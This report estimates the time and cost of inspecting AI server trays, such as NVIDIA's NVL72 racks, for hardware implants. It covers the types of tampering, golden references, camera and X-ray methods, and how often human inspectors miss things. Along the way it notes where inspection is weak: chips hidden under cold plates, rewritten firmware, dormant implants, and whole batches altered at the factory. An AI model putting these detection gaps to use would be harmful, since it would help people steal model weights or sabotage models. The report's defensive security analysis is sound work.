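# Inspecting AI Servers for Physical Tampering: Time, Cost and Cluster Build Schedules

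## What is in a GPU server, and what would an inspector look for?

Physical inspection of a server means opening it and looking, or X-raying its circuit boards, to find out whether someone has added or swapped a part. AI companies have a particular reason to care, because the servers that train and run their most capable models hold the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. RAND (2024) points out that a thief who has the weights can readily use the model without restrictions or monitoring. These servers are grouped in clusters, which are halls of near-identical machines whose main chips are graphics processing units (GPUs).

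An implant is a part that someone adds to hardware, or swaps into it, to spy on it or control it. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu et al., 2020), a survey of circuit-board tampering, distinguishes seeding, in which an attacker alters the product during manufacture, from interdiction, in which an attacker intercepts it between the factory and the customer. Possible aims include stealing model weights and sabotage. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports the security firm Eclypsium's argument that someone who tampers with the infrastructure underneath a model could bias what it does, for example so that it writes code with weaker security checks. Eclypsium's examples include firmware, the software stored in a machine's own chips. Cameras and X-ray machines can't detect rewritten firmware, because it looks exactly like the original.

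### The rack and its trays

The usual example of a large AI server is NVIDIA's NVL72, a cabinet of servers (a rack) that works as one machine with 72 GPUs. For the GB200 version, NVIDIA's *Hardware* page lists 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays. A compute tray is a sliding server about 4.5 centimetres high, with four GPUs, two general-purpose processors (CPUs), network cards, drives and a management controller. A switch tray is the same height and connects the GPUs to one another. The later GB300 version has the same number of each tray, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* page. The newest version, Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA says is in full production, still has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each compute tray holds two of those CPUs, so there are still 18 compute trays.

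Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, count 5,184 copper cables running behind the trays between the GPUs and the switch chips. The rack also has eight power shelves, two small network switches for management traffic, and coolant pipes.

One NVIDIA blog post lists a rack at one and a half tons and more than 600,000 parts, but later lists an NVL72 system at two tons and 1.2 million parts, without explaining the difference. The larger count is closer to the roughly 1.3 million components that Particle News' *Nvidia details Vera Rubin AI rack with 10x performance per watt* reports for the newest rack. Divided evenly among 27 trays, the two Blackwell counts come to about 22,000 and 44,000 parts per tray. These averages are crude because cables and power shelves account for some of the parts, but they give the order of magnitude. At either weight, the tray is a more sensible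 unit of inspection than the rack.

The table lists the parts of a GB200 rack that an inspector would care about most, with the number of each. The rack totals are calculated from the counts per tray.

| Part | Per compute tray | Per rack | Liquid-cooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main board ("Bianca") | 2 | 36 | in part |
| GPU | 4 | 72 | yes |
| CPU | 2 | 36 | yes |
| ConnectX network chip | 4 | 72 | yes |
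| BlueField network card | 2 | 36 | no |
| Drive | 5 | 90 | no |
| Management controller (BMC) | 3 | 63, with one in each switch tray | no |
| NVLink switch chip | none | 18, two in each switch tray | yes |
| Power supply | none | 48, six in each power shelf | no |

A reference cluster of 1,400 such racks has 100,800 GPUs, 25,200 compute trays, 12,600 switch trays and 50,400 main boards. NVIDIA and its partners make about 1,000 GB300 racks a week, so the cluster equals about a week and a half of world production.

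### Inside a compute tray

Each Bianca board carries one CPU and two GPUs. The ConnectX chips, which link the GPUs to the rest of the cluster, sit on smaller mezzanine boards that plug into the top of the Bianca boards. According to Patel and colleagues, the boards are stacked so that a single cold plate, a metal block with liquid running through it, can sit on top of the CPU, GPUs and network chips and cool them together. Cables run from the mezzanine boards to the network sockets at the front of the tray. A separate power board converts the rack's 48-volt supply to 12 volts. Eight fans blow air over the components that aren't liquid-cooled.

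According to NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* page, liquid cools the CPUs, GPUs, ConnectX chips and switch chips, and air cools the rest. With the lid off, a camera can see nearly all of the air-cooled parts but almost none of the liquid-cooled ones. The most valuable chips in the tray, and the board immediately around them, are under metal that also absorbs X-rays.

An inspector can see the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own network port. Administrators use it to monitor a server and reinstall its operating system remotely. It helps that this part is visible, because an attacker who controls it has much of an administrator's access to the server. The GB200 tray has one BMC for the tray itself and one on each BlueField card. These are network cards with their own processors, which can handle storage and security work separately from the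 main CPUs.

Not every tray matches the table, and an inspector has to know why. The GB300 tray has one BlueField card where the GB200 reference design has two, and Patel and colleagues expected most buyers to leave the card out. The correct number of BlueField cards in a tray is therefore two, one or none, depending on the order. Storage also varies. Patel and colleagues describe eight drive bays at the front, while NVIDIA's DGX configuration lists four data drives.

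NVIDIA removed the fans, the hoses and almost all the cables from inside the Vera Rubin tray. The "cableless" tray still has two cables, according to Andrew Bell, a senior NVIDIA hardware executive quoted by Fast Company Middle East. NVIDIA replaced the rest with a midplane, a circuit board across the middle of the tray that the other boards plug into. Tom's Hardware describes the layout as two superchip boards (one CPU and two GPUs each), with ConnectX cards at either side of the front and a BlueField card between them.

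A tray with fewer cables is easier to check by eye. It is also quicker to assemble, taking about five minutes by NVIDIA's figure, compared with more than an hour and a half for a Blackwell tray. But some parts are probably harder to inspect. Liquid cooling for the whole tray is likely to put more of the board under metal, and signals that once ran through cables an inspector could follow now run through the inner layers of a circuit board.

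The big chips are also a tiny share of the components. NVIDIA counts 1,296 of its own chips and memory chips in a Vera Rubin rack, or about one in a thousand of the rack's 1.3 million components. Nearly all the others are small parts, which Particle News reports come from more than 80 suppliers in at least 20 countries. An implant that resembles a small part would therefore be among a great many similar-looking parts.

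### Four sizes of tampering

The largest thing an attacker could add is a loose device in the chassis, such as a tracker taped to a wall of the tray or an extra card in an empty slot. An inspector who opens the tray and compares it with a photograph of a correct one should see the device without special equipment. It should also be visible in a single flat X-ray image (a radiograph) of the tray. A device that looks as if it belongs is harder to spot, such as a network card in a slot that this customer left empty.

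In 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China illegally. According to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), the trackers were mostly in the packaging, though in one case they were inside the servers, and the largest were about the size of a smartphone. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and could not establish when or how anyone inserted the devices. Dell said it knew of no such programme, and NVIDIA said it does not install secret trackers. Smugglers had begun routinely checking shipments from Dell and Supermicro, and they sometimes found and removed trackers, despite having no design files and presumably no laboratory.

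An extra chip on a board is harder to find because it may be only a few millimetres across, among thousands of legitimate parts. Mehta and colleagues note that ordinary cameras struggle with anything smaller than the printed text on a board, while optical microscopes can pick out single pins and traces but need many small images to cover a large board. Factories use automated optical inspection (AOI), in which cameras photograph the board and software compares the picture with a reference. AOI could in principle show any added chip in plain view, but to check under a cold plate, the inspector has to remove the plate or use X-rays.

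This is the size of implant in Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 story about Supermicro, a large maker of server boards. As Mehta and colleagues retell it, subcontractors in China added a tiny chip to Supermicro's boards during manufacture. The chip connected to the management controller, made the board contact outside computers, and prepared the operating system to accept new code from them. Evaluators working for Amazon supposedly found it. Mehta and colleagues treat the story as fact, but it rests on 17 sources whom Bloomberg did not name. Supermicro denied it, as did Amazon and Apple, the companies that supposedly found the chips. It is safer to read the story as a description of an implant that engineers find plausible than as proof that anyone has shipped one.

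The chips Bloomberg described were also said to look like signal conditioning couplers, a common part on motherboards. That kind of disguise is close to the next size down, a swapped chip in a normal package. The board has the right number of parts in the right places, but one of them is not what it appears to be. A camera helps only if the attacker got the markings or the dimensions wrong. An X-ray image can show the outline of the silicon inside the package and how it connects to the board, which an inspector can compare with a genuine part. But X-ray imaging cannot identify components on its own, which Mehta and colleagues list among its weaknesses. They also discuss terahertz imaging, which could show what is inside a plastic package but cannot penetrate metal.

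The smallest changes are those inside a board or a chip. A modern circuit board is a stack of copper and fibreglass layers, and Bloomberg's account included very thin chips hidden between them, where no camera would see them. Computed tomography (CT), which combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, could show a foreign object between the layers or a rerouted connection. But no X-ray machine that a factory would use on boards can resolve a single transistor inside a chip, and NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion of them. None of the methods here would detect a change made to the chip's design before manufacture.

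An implant has to connect to something, so electrical tests can find some implants, but Mehta and colleagues find that each test misses those that don't affect what it checks. Probing points on a board detects only an implant that changes those points, and running the board through its functions detects only one that alters those functions. An implant that stays dormant until someone activates it would pass both tests before then. They conclude that visual inspection, in the broad sense that includes X-rays, could detect every type of implant on a board if the inspector combines several kinds of imaging, but they say only that it could "potentially" do so.

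### The golden reference

All of these imaging methods work by finding differences from a trusted reference, which engineers call a golden reference. It can be a trusted unit, a set of images of trusted units, or the design files. The design files are the best of these. They include the layout of each board and its netlist, the full list of what connects to what. Mehta and colleagues rate automated visual inspection as most versatile when a golden netlist or layout file is available.

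The manufacturer has those files and the buyer usually doesn't, but a buyer can compare servers with each other. This can work well if an attacker intercepted a few trays on their way to the customer, because those trays will differ from the rest. The comparison finds nothing if the attacker got into the factory and altered the whole batch, since all the trays will match. The Bloomberg story, true or not, illustrates why knowing the design matters. The evaluators supposedly recognised the chip because it was not part of the board's original design, which they would have needed to know.

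The buyer's other problem is that genuine servers vary. NVIDIA lets partners build their own versions of the NVL72, in more than 150 factories. Patel and colleagues describe dozens of deployment variants, and three suppliers for the connectors and cables that carry traffic between the GPUs, with shares that change over time. Two genuine trays can therefore differ in many small ways, and each difference could cause a false alarm, where the software or the inspector flags something harmless. A manufacturer can look up whether it approved a second supplier for a given part, but a buyer has to ask. Some of the largest cloud companies design their own network cards and so hold the files for those, but the Bianca board is still NVIDIA's.

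Electronic checks depend on the maker in the same way. The US standards agency, NIST (2022), drafted a guide for confirming that the parts inside a laptop or server are genuine, and its method relies on information that the vendor stores in each device. NVIDIA's attestation service for Vera Rubin lets a customer verify cryptographically that the GPUs, CPUs, network cards and firmware match reference measurements that NVIDIA supplies. The service is a strong check against a counterfeit GPU and a useful one against altered firmware, but a poor one against an added chip the size of a coupler, which has no identity to report and need not respond to the check.

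### What security frameworks ask for

RAND's 2024 study is the starting point for most discussion of security at AI companies. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and sorted defences into five security levels. Its list of attacks covers the hardware supply chain. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes unauthorized access through equipment that the organization uses. RAND deliberately limited the study to theft of the model's weights and excluded the model's integrity, so it does not cover implants meant for sabotage, the kind Eclypsium worries about.

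The SL5 Task Force is devoted to SL5, the fifth and highest level. Its *About* page describes a non-profit, founded in March 2025, that wants frontier AI infrastructure to withstand nation-state attacks by 2028 or 2029. Supply chain security is one of five workstreams in its *Security Architecture Overview*, alongside network, physical, machine and personnel security. The design in the overview also isolates the cluster's network from the outside. That would prevent the chip in Bloomberg's story from contacting other computers, but it wouldn't stop an implant that has its own radio or one that only does damage.

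For hardware, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* refers to NIST SP 800-161, a document on managing supply-chain risk. The US National Security Agency's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) is written for buyers who already follow SP 800-161, and adds tests for newly delivered servers and laptops. The guide recommends treating a device that fails as defective and sending it back. That is sensible for a laptop, but a buyer who suspects an implant in a server tray might prefer to keep the tray and take it apart, and a buyer with a cluster to fill has to find a replacement.

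Published estimates of the time or cost of a full physical inspection, in minutes per server or dollars per rack, are hard to find. Manufacturers of inspection machines publish speeds for boards, and NVIDIA publishes assembly times for trays, but these figures were produced for other purposes and have to be combined to make an estimate.

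## How long does it take to open one server and check it by eye or camera?

A technician needs roughly an hour to pull a compute tray from the rack, take off the lid, photograph the inside, check the pictures and put everything back. Seeing under the cold plates and behind the boards takes nearly six hours of work for a GB200 or GB300 tray and about three for a Vera Rubin tray. These estimates, based on assembly times, service manuals and experiments on inspectors, could each be wrong by a factor of two or more.

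### Assembly time as a starting point

The nearest published figures are for assembly. In Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables*, NVIDIA's Andrew Bell says a GB200 or GB300 tray takes two to three hours to assemble. Each tray has 50 or 60 cables, which add 100 to 120 steps. When NVIDIA started building these trays, each had about a 20% chance of being assembled correctly the first time. The Vera Rubin tray takes five minutes to assemble and has a 95% chance, even in a factory that has never built one. Bell expects this to rise to 98% or 99% after a month.

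NVIDIA's figures vary. One of its technical posts gives nearly two hours for the older tray, and its 2026 live blog gives one minute for the new one. The difference between one minute and five hardly matters, because the rest of an inspection takes much longer. More importantly, the five-minute figure is for robots assembling the Vera Rubin tray, whereas a person took around two and a half hours to assemble the older one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*. A person should be fairly quick with the new tray too. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* gives a first-hand account of a retention arm that lets the main boards slide in and out within seconds. But five minutes is a production-line figure, and a technician in a data centre probably won't match it.

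Assembly time is only a guide to inspection time. Inspection can take longer because the inspector has to take the tray apart and look at it before putting it back together, while factory workers start with finished boards, have the parts laid out in front of them, and repeat the same job all day. It can also be faster because the inspector can leave many parts in place, such as the fans and the drive bays. The five minutes for Vera Rubin probably cover sliding complete modules into a chassis, with the cold plates already attached, so they are little help in estimating how long it takes to remove a cold plate.

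### Getting the tray onto a bench

The inspector first records the tray's serial number and position and photographs the outside. The tray then has to come out of the rack. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, which covers its version of the GB300 NVL72, is for trained technicians only. The technician powers the tray down, unplugs the external cables, slides the tray out, releases two latches and moves it onto a mechanical lift. Lenovo's lifting warning covers loads of 18 to 55 kilograms. Lenovo also warns against having several trays open at once, because the rack could tip over, so a second crew working on the same rack would have to wait.

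Coolant can add work. Before sending a tray back to Lenovo, a technician blows out the coolant with compressed air at 25 psi (about 1.7 times atmospheric pressure) for around five minutes, fills the tray with nitrogen to the same pressure, and attaches a tag with the date, the pressure and their name. An inspector who only needs to remove the lid can presumably cap the connectors and leave the coolant inside. A replacement tray arrives full of nitrogen, and someone has to fill it with coolant before it goes into the rack. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* describes pumping in coolant until the bubbles stop, then opening and closing a valve several times to release the last of the air.

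The same instructions include an optional check of the nitrogen pressure on arrival. The check helps find leaks, but lifting the lid doesn't open the coolant loop, so a good reading isn't evidence that the tray has stayed shut since it left the factory.

NVIDIA's (2025) service manual for the DGX GB200, its own-brand version of the rack, lists three parts that customers can replace in their own data centres: power supplies, the management modules in the power shelves, and cache drives. For anything else, the customer has to contact NVIDIA's support team. A buyer who wants to open every tray would therefore need to settle this with the manufacturer beforehand. Lenovo's instructions do allow for a "self-maintainer", a customer who does the work that Lenovo's technicians would otherwise do, and the largest buyers are presumably self-maintainers.

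### What stays hidden when the cold plates stay on

With the lid off a GB200 tray, the cold plates still hide the main chips and the small parts packed around them, and someone has to move the cables aside before a camera can get a good view of the rest. The camera also cannot see the underside of the main boards, and reaching it can require removing the cold plate as well.

Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board* shows roughly what the work involves, though the board belongs to a different server from the NVL72, with the same family of chips under a similar plate. The technician removes the cover, a cross bar and the rear wall, then disconnects every cable from the board and takes out the network mezzanine and the copper bars that carry power. Next, the technician takes a smaller metal plate off the top of the cold plate, cleans away its heat-conducting putty with alcohol, and attaches a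 special handle with eight thumbscrews. Only then can the technician loosen the 15 or 21 screws that hold the cold plate, in a set order, and flip the plate over onto the cross bar. After more cleaning, the technician undoes five more screws and lifts the board out.

At that point the inspector can see both sides of the board, including the outsides of the chip packages. Lenovo doesn't give a time for these steps. It lists three purpose-made jigs and fixtures, one of them for the thermal material between the chips and the plate, and warns about damaging the water loop.

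Vera Rubin allows a quicker, intermediate check. Its main boards slide out in seconds, so an inspector could photograph their undersides in perhaps ten extra minutes, assuming that the cold plates come out with the boards and nothing else blocks the view. The tops would stay covered, but this would still be an improvement over the GB200 design for a buyer worried about a chip soldered to the back of a board.

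### Camera systems

Taking the pictures is quick. Mehta and colleagues estimate that a digital camera takes seconds per image and an optical microscope takes minutes. They also describe structured light imaging, which projects a pattern onto the board and measures the height of each part from how the pattern bends. It takes minutes per board and cannot read part numbers, but it should be good at finding a chip soldered on top of another chip, because the stack would be too tall.

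Some factories already photograph GB200 and GB300 trays as they build them. Shedletsky, in *Instrumental Taps AI and Accelerated Computing to Speed Server Production With NVIDIA*, describes a system that her company, Instrumental, supplies to NVIDIA's manufacturing network. Cameras above the workstations photograph every tray at several stages of assembly, and the software runs 30 to 250 checks in a few seconds. It looks for half-closed latches, bent pins, wrong parts, missing thermal material and badly routed cables. It also learns what normal variation looks like, so it can flag problems nobody has labelled in advance. A search for implants needs roughly this ability, although Instrumental built the system to catch accidental mistakes and Shedletsky gives no detection rates. The factory has a big advantage over any later inspector because its cameras can photograph the boards before the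 cables and cold plates go on.

Shedletsky also writes that most manufacturers still rely heavily on manual inspection, because trays vary too much for conventional machine vision. A buyer inspecting trays from several suppliers would have the same problem.

The most direct evidence on detecting tampering by camera comes from a preprint, *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (Weiss, 2025). Its system runs pictures that AOI machines already produce through two models. One finds and classifies each component, and the other traces the outline of its body and solder pads. The software compares the result with a layout learned from 20 to 100 reference boards, and a third model sorts any differences into types such as missing, added, rotated or piggybacked (one part soldered on top of another). Weiss trained the system on clean production boards and on scrap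 boards from recycling centres, some washed and some left dirty.

The system flagged a piggybacked chip that standard automated optical inspection had passed, a wire added between two points after production, and a crystal oscillator that was electrically equivalent to the right one but came from a different manufacturer. It also caught a Vishay part that the factory had logged as Panasonic. Weiss reports more than 99.3% accuracy at detecting anomalies, with under 0.5% false positives and under 1% false negatives, in less than a second per board.

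Those headline rates are hard to rely on. Weiss does not say how many tampered boards they are based on, or whether a false positive means a wrongly flagged board or a wrongly flagged component. The distinction matters for an AI server because NVIDIA counts 17,000 components on each of the two main boards in a Vera Rubin tray. A false-positive rate of up to 0.5% could mean as many as 170 false alarms per tray if it applies to components, or up to about one wrongly flagged tray in a hundred if it applies to boards. The data are not public, and Weiss worked for Cybord.ai, a company in this business.

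The first step, finding the components, is better documented. The model located 96% of components on clean boards and 89% on dirty scrap boards. Missing 4% of a 17,000-part board would leave 680 parts unlocated, and the system might well overlook an implant among them. Resolution is also a concern because Weiss shrank the training images to 640 pixels on a side. If one such image had to cover a board 30 centimetres wide, each pixel would span about half a millimetre, and a two-millimetre implant would be four pixels across. Dividing the board into many smaller images solves this but requires more processing. Weiss reports up to 10 milliseconds per component, so handling 17,000 components one at a time would take just under three minutes, still far less than opening the tray.

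Getting reference boards is a bigger practical burden for a buyer. Each tray has two main boards, so 20 to 100 reference boards means stripping 10 to 50 trays before the inspection itself can start, and more if the trays come in several variants. The buyer also has to assume that those trays have not been tampered with.

### How much do people miss?

Researchers have known for decades that human inspectors miss many defects. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, Drury and colleagues cite typical error rates of 20% to 30% for inspection tasks of any complexity, and note that inspectors miss real defects far more often than they reject good items.

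In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See, at Sandia National Laboratories, tested 82 people who inspect parts for US nuclear weapons and so have perhaps the strongest reasons to be careful. They examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect and rejected 85% of the bad ones, compared with an industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of the good ones. Because a server tray has many parts, an inspector with that error rate would raise false alarms on almost every tray.

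In a more recent experiment, described in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) showed 200 pictures of circuit boards to 48 experienced workers at a Siemens factory. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective, with faults such as a missing or incorrect component. All the workers saw a quality score that software had given each picture, and some also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area. Workers with only the score found 82% of the defective boards. Those with the heatmap found 93%, about the same as the software alone. Both groups took about five seconds per picture. The reported averages imply that workers without a heatmap wrongly rejected about 5% of good boards, and those with one under 1%.

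This is good evidence that a person and a camera system should work together on a tray inspection, with the software pointing to a place on the board and the person deciding. Older research led See, Drury and colleagues to a compatible conclusion, that searching is the part of the job people do worst. The Siemens experiment had no group working without software, so it can't show how well those workers would have done alone.

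Real implants would be harder to find than these defects, such as missing capacitors, because an attacker would choose a part that looks right. Implants may also be much rarer, which would make them easier to miss. In the Siemens experiment 14% of the boards were defective, whereas a buyer might inspect thousands of trays that contain no implants.

People miss more targets simply because targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which cutting the share of pictures that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 publications on the problem. The main cause is that searchers need more evidence before they report a target, although they can still tell one from a harmless object. Earlier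 studies found much the same pattern in radiologists and airport security officers as in novices. So a miss rate of 30% is a reasonable guess for a person looking for implants unaided, and it could easily be higher.

Planting targets may help inspectors stay alert. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which searchers stayed more alert when targets became rare again if they had first done a short burst of work with many targets and feedback on their answers. A buyer could create such bursts by slipping in trays with a known extra part. Rest matters too, and See, Drury and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection. Hiring for talent seems less promising, because a Sandia team that tested more than 1,000 airport security officers found no test, or group of tests, that explained more than 4% of the differences in their accuracy.

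The other obvious remedy is to have several people check each tray. Instrumental, which sells an alternative to human inspection, describes manufacturers whose inspectors check each device three times. A well-disguised part is likely to fool every inspector, so extra checks help less than they would if inspectors' misses were independent. With independent misses, if each inspector missed 20% of implants, two together would miss 4% and three would miss less than 1%. In the weapons-parts experiment, using inspectors' confidence to decide which parts needed another look did not work well.

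People have some advantages over a fixed camera. They can push a cable aside, tilt the board under a lamp, and wonder why a label is crooked. Automated optical inspection (AOI) was not yet dependable on three-dimensional assemblies in 2017, according to See, Drury and colleagues, and an open GB200 tray full of cables is such an assembly. The camera is better at repetitive work, such as comparing the 16,000th part with the reference to the same standard as the first.

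### Putting it back together

Opening a tray can break it. Static electricity can damage the boards, and the connectors at the back are delicate enough that Lenovo tells technicians not to use a tray if any connector is damaged or has debris in it. An inspector reassembling a tray could also cause the same kinds of faults that Instrumental's cameras catch in the factory: half-seated plugs, bent pins, damaged thermal material and misplaced leak sensors.

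Bell's figures give a rough idea of how often this would happen. If 110 cabling steps left only 20% of the early GB200 trays correct, and all the errors came from those steps, workers made a mistake in about 1.5% of steps. An inspector with that error rate who disturbed ten connections would make a mistake on about one tray in seven. Factories improved with practice, and at an error rate of 0.6% per step, about half the trays would be right the first time. An inspection crew would need practice too, which is a good reason to begin with trays that nobody needs urgently.

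After closing the tray, the crew has to test it, starting with a leak test if anyone has touched the cooling. For the DGX GB200, NVIDIA recommends a stress test of the GPUs, CPU, memory and storage after servicing. It takes about 20 minutes, and the technician can do other work while it runs. A tray that passes is working, but it could still have a fault that appears only after weeks of heat and vibration, such as a plug that isn't fully seated.

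### Person-hours per tray

The estimates below are for a practised crew working on one compute tray. They exclude travel, breaks, repairs to damaged parts and building a golden reference. "Lid off" means the cold plates and boards stay in place. The lid-off figures are the same for both designs because the cables have little effect on how long it takes to lift a lid. "Full" means removing the cold plates and photographing both sides of the boards.

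Rebuilding a GB200 or GB300 tray after a full inspection takes the published assembly time of two hours in the low case, two and a half in the middle case and three in the high case. Taking the tray apart takes half as long as rebuilding it in the low and middle cases, and the same time in the high case. There is no comparable published figure for Vera Rubin, so its times for stripping and rebuilding are guesses. They include five minutes to remove the modules and five to refit them, with the rest of the time for the cold plates.

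The comparison time depends on how much of the work software does. In the middle case, software compares the pictures and a person spends five seconds on each of 170 flagged parts, or about 15 minutes in all. In the high case, a person does everything by eye. If each picture shows 100 parts, a tray with 34,000 parts needs 340 pictures. At ten seconds per picture, the limit in the Siemens experiment, the comparison takes close to an hour. With only the lid off, the inspector sees perhaps half as much.

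Each cell gives low, middle and high figures, in person-minutes except in the last row.

| Step | Lid off, either design | Full, GB200 or GB300 | Full, Vera Rubin | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and log | 3 / 5 / 10 | 3 / 5 / 10 | 3 / 5 / 10 | Guess |
| Take out of rack and refit | 10 / 20 / 40 | 10 / 20 / 40 | 10 / 20 / 40 | Two people for 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Drain and refill coolant | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 20 / 40 | 0 / 20 / 40 | Zero if the coolant stays in or the crew would have to fill a new tray anyway |
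| Open or strip | 2 / 5 / 10 | 60 / 75 / 180 | 20 / 40 / 80 | As described above; guess for the lid |
| Photograph | 2 / 5 / 15 | 5 / 15 / 30 | 5 / 15 / 30 | Guess, mostly for positioning |
| Compare and check differences | 3 / 8 / 30 | 5 / 15 / 60 | 5 / 15 / 60 | Software in the low and middle cases, by eye in the high case |
| Close or rebuild | 2 / 5 / 10 | 120 / 150 / 180 | 30 / 60 / 120 | As described above; guess for the lid |
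| Correct assembly mistakes | 0 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 30 / 96 | 0 / 3 / 24 | Middle: one hour each for 0%, 50% and 5% of trays. High: two hours each for 5%, 80% and 20% |
| Test for leaks and function | 5 / 10 / 20 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 5 / 10 / 20 | Staff time only |
| **Total, person-hours** | **0.5 / 1.0 / 2.7** | **3.5 / 5.7 / 10.9** | **1.3 / 3.1 / 7.1** | Sum of the rows |

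## How long does it take to X-ray one server board?

A factory X-ray machine would take about two minutes to scan a 400 by 300 millimetre server board. A laboratory scan that recovers the wiring inside the same board would take about three days at the rate University of Florida researchers achieved. Both figures exclude the time a technician needs to take the board out of its tray. Reaching the main boards of a GB200 tray takes hours of manual work, so the two-minute scan would add very little to the inspection, but the three-day scan would take far longer than all the other steps combined.

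### Three kinds of X-ray picture

A radiograph is a single picture taken with the board between an X-ray source and a flat detector. Solder and copper stand out because they absorb more of the beam than plastic or fibreglass. But the picture has no depth, so a capacitor on the underside of the board overlaps whatever is above it in the image. Shichiro's *Development of super high-speed CT X-ray automatic inspection system*, which describes machines made by the Japanese company Omron, rates the radiograph as the fastest method but the one with the poorest images.

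The overlap is a serious problem on boards with parts on both sides. James Benson, a marketing engineer at the test-equipment maker Agilent, reported in Circuits Assembly in 2007 that 25 to 35% of solder joints overlap on typical communications boards of medium to high complexity. Across all the boards in the evaluation, the range was about 8% to 40%, with the lowest figure coming from a simple car-electronics board, a type that designers usually lay out with flat X-rays in mind. Benson was arguing for the faster 3D machines that Agilent wanted to sell, but the overlap depends on where the joints are on the board. AI server boards are probably at the upper end of the range or beyond it.

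A radiograph can still help find tampering. A factory needs a clear view of each solder joint to judge its shape, but an inspector with a golden reference only has to notice that something has changed. An extra chip and its solder would alter the radiograph even if they sat behind another part. However, a small change is easy to miss against something dense, and the inspector can't tell from the radiograph which side of the board it is on.

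Limited-angle tomography, or tomosynthesis, separates the two sides of the board by taking several pictures from a limited range of angles. Parts at different heights shift by different amounts between pictures, as near and far objects do from a moving train. Software lines up the pictures so that one height is sharp and the others blur, which produces a slice through the board at that height. Some of the blur remains, and Shichiro notes that it gets worse for slices far from the height the machine is focused on.

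In full CT, the machine takes X-ray images from 360 degrees around the board. An inspector can then view a slice in any direction, with much less blur from other heights. According to Shichiro, it gives the best images of the three methods, but it takes the longest and usually exposes the board to the most radiation.

### The scan-time formula

An X-ray machine images one area at a time, called its field of view, and a large board needs many views. The total time is roughly:

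scan time = (board area ÷ usable area per view) × seconds per view + time for loading and moving

The usable area is smaller than the field of view if the software needs overlap to join neighbouring views. With square views that overlap by 20% in each direction, each view adds 64% of its area (0.8 × 0.8). The numbers of rows and columns also have to be rounded up to whole numbers.

Shichiro's figures for Omron's machines fit this formula well. The older machine, the VT-X700, stopped for every picture and took 7.7 seconds per view. In its successor, the VT-X750, the source and detector keep circling while they take the pictures, and software reduces the resulting blur. This cut the time per view to 3.2 seconds and the time for one customer's car-electronics board from about 70 seconds to 35. The customer's production line needed 37 seconds or less.

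Both totals make sense if the board needed eight views and everything else took about nine seconds. Eight views take 62 seconds at 7.7 seconds each and 26 seconds at 3.2 seconds each. At the faster speed, the other nine seconds would be about a quarter of the total.

The next version of the machine also saved some of that time by speeding up and slowing down between views so that it never has to stop, as Shichiro describes in a later paper, *High-speed Inspection Technology by Continuous Movement between Fields of View*. In a test with eight views of a customer's board, this cut imaging time by about 30% and travelling time by about 40%, making the machine about 1.5 times as fast overall. Customers increasingly ask for 30 seconds or less for a board of about 200 by 200 millimetres.

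### Factory machines and large boards

Manufacturers call these machines automated X-ray inspection (AXI) systems and sell them mainly for checking solder joints. The German manufacturer GOEPEL electronic (2015) quoted about 40 seconds for a 216 by 164 millimetre board with more than 8,000 solder joints. It said the machine uses tomosynthesis and captures both sides of the board in one pass.

Omron's current figure, from its *VT-X750* brochure, is better at around 20 seconds for both sides of a 160 by 240 millimetre board, not counting loading and unloading. But that board is fairly simple, with about 1,500 small components and ten larger ones, while a Vera Rubin main board has 17,000 components. The area to scan matters most in the formula, but a crowded board is likely to need finer pixels and therefore more views.

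Several factory machines can hold boards much bigger than 400 by 300 millimetres. The largest version of the VT-X750 takes boards up to 1,200 by 660 millimetres. Electronics For You's *High-Speed 3D X-Ray Inspection System* describes a Test Research, Inc. machine that takes boards up to 1,000 by 660 millimetres. The company says it performs up to 20% better than its predecessor. The biggest machine, ViTrox's *V810Ai S2 XLW*, takes boards up to 1,320 by 1,320 millimetres and 25 kilograms.

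Manufacturers are also marketing these machines for AI hardware. Omron's *How to Achieve Next-Level Clarity for Complex GenAI Server Boards* (2026) argues that flat X-rays are no longer good enough for such boards, partly because heatsinks and shields cover many of the joints. Saki (2023) announced that its newest CT machine had halved the time per board. Neither company gives a time for an AI server board, so an estimate has to be scaled up from the times for smaller boards.

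The closest published case to X-raying an AI server board comes from Waygate Technologies, Baker Hughes' inspection business. *Transforming Large PCB Inspection with Phoenix V|tome|x M Neo* describes an unnamed technology company that needed to find faults in AI data-centre boards of up to 19 by 30 inches (48 by 76 centimetres). The company had been cutting up failed boards to examine them, at a cost of $300,000 to $500,000 per board. After a two-year evaluation, it chose a Waygate CT machine that could scan a whole board and then take close-ups of parts such as power transistors, connectors and processors.

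This is good evidence that CT works on very large, expensive boards, although it comes from the seller. It is weaker evidence about speed, because Baker Hughes gives no scan times and a failure-analysis laboratory can spend days on a board worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company was also looking for bad solder and cracked connections in places where it had reason to expect them, which is easier than looking for an implant that could be anywhere.

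Someone has to program the X-ray machine once for each board design before the first scan. ViTrox says this takes four hours to a day and a half, starting from the board's design file. A buyer without that file would have to build a reference from scans of trusted boards instead.

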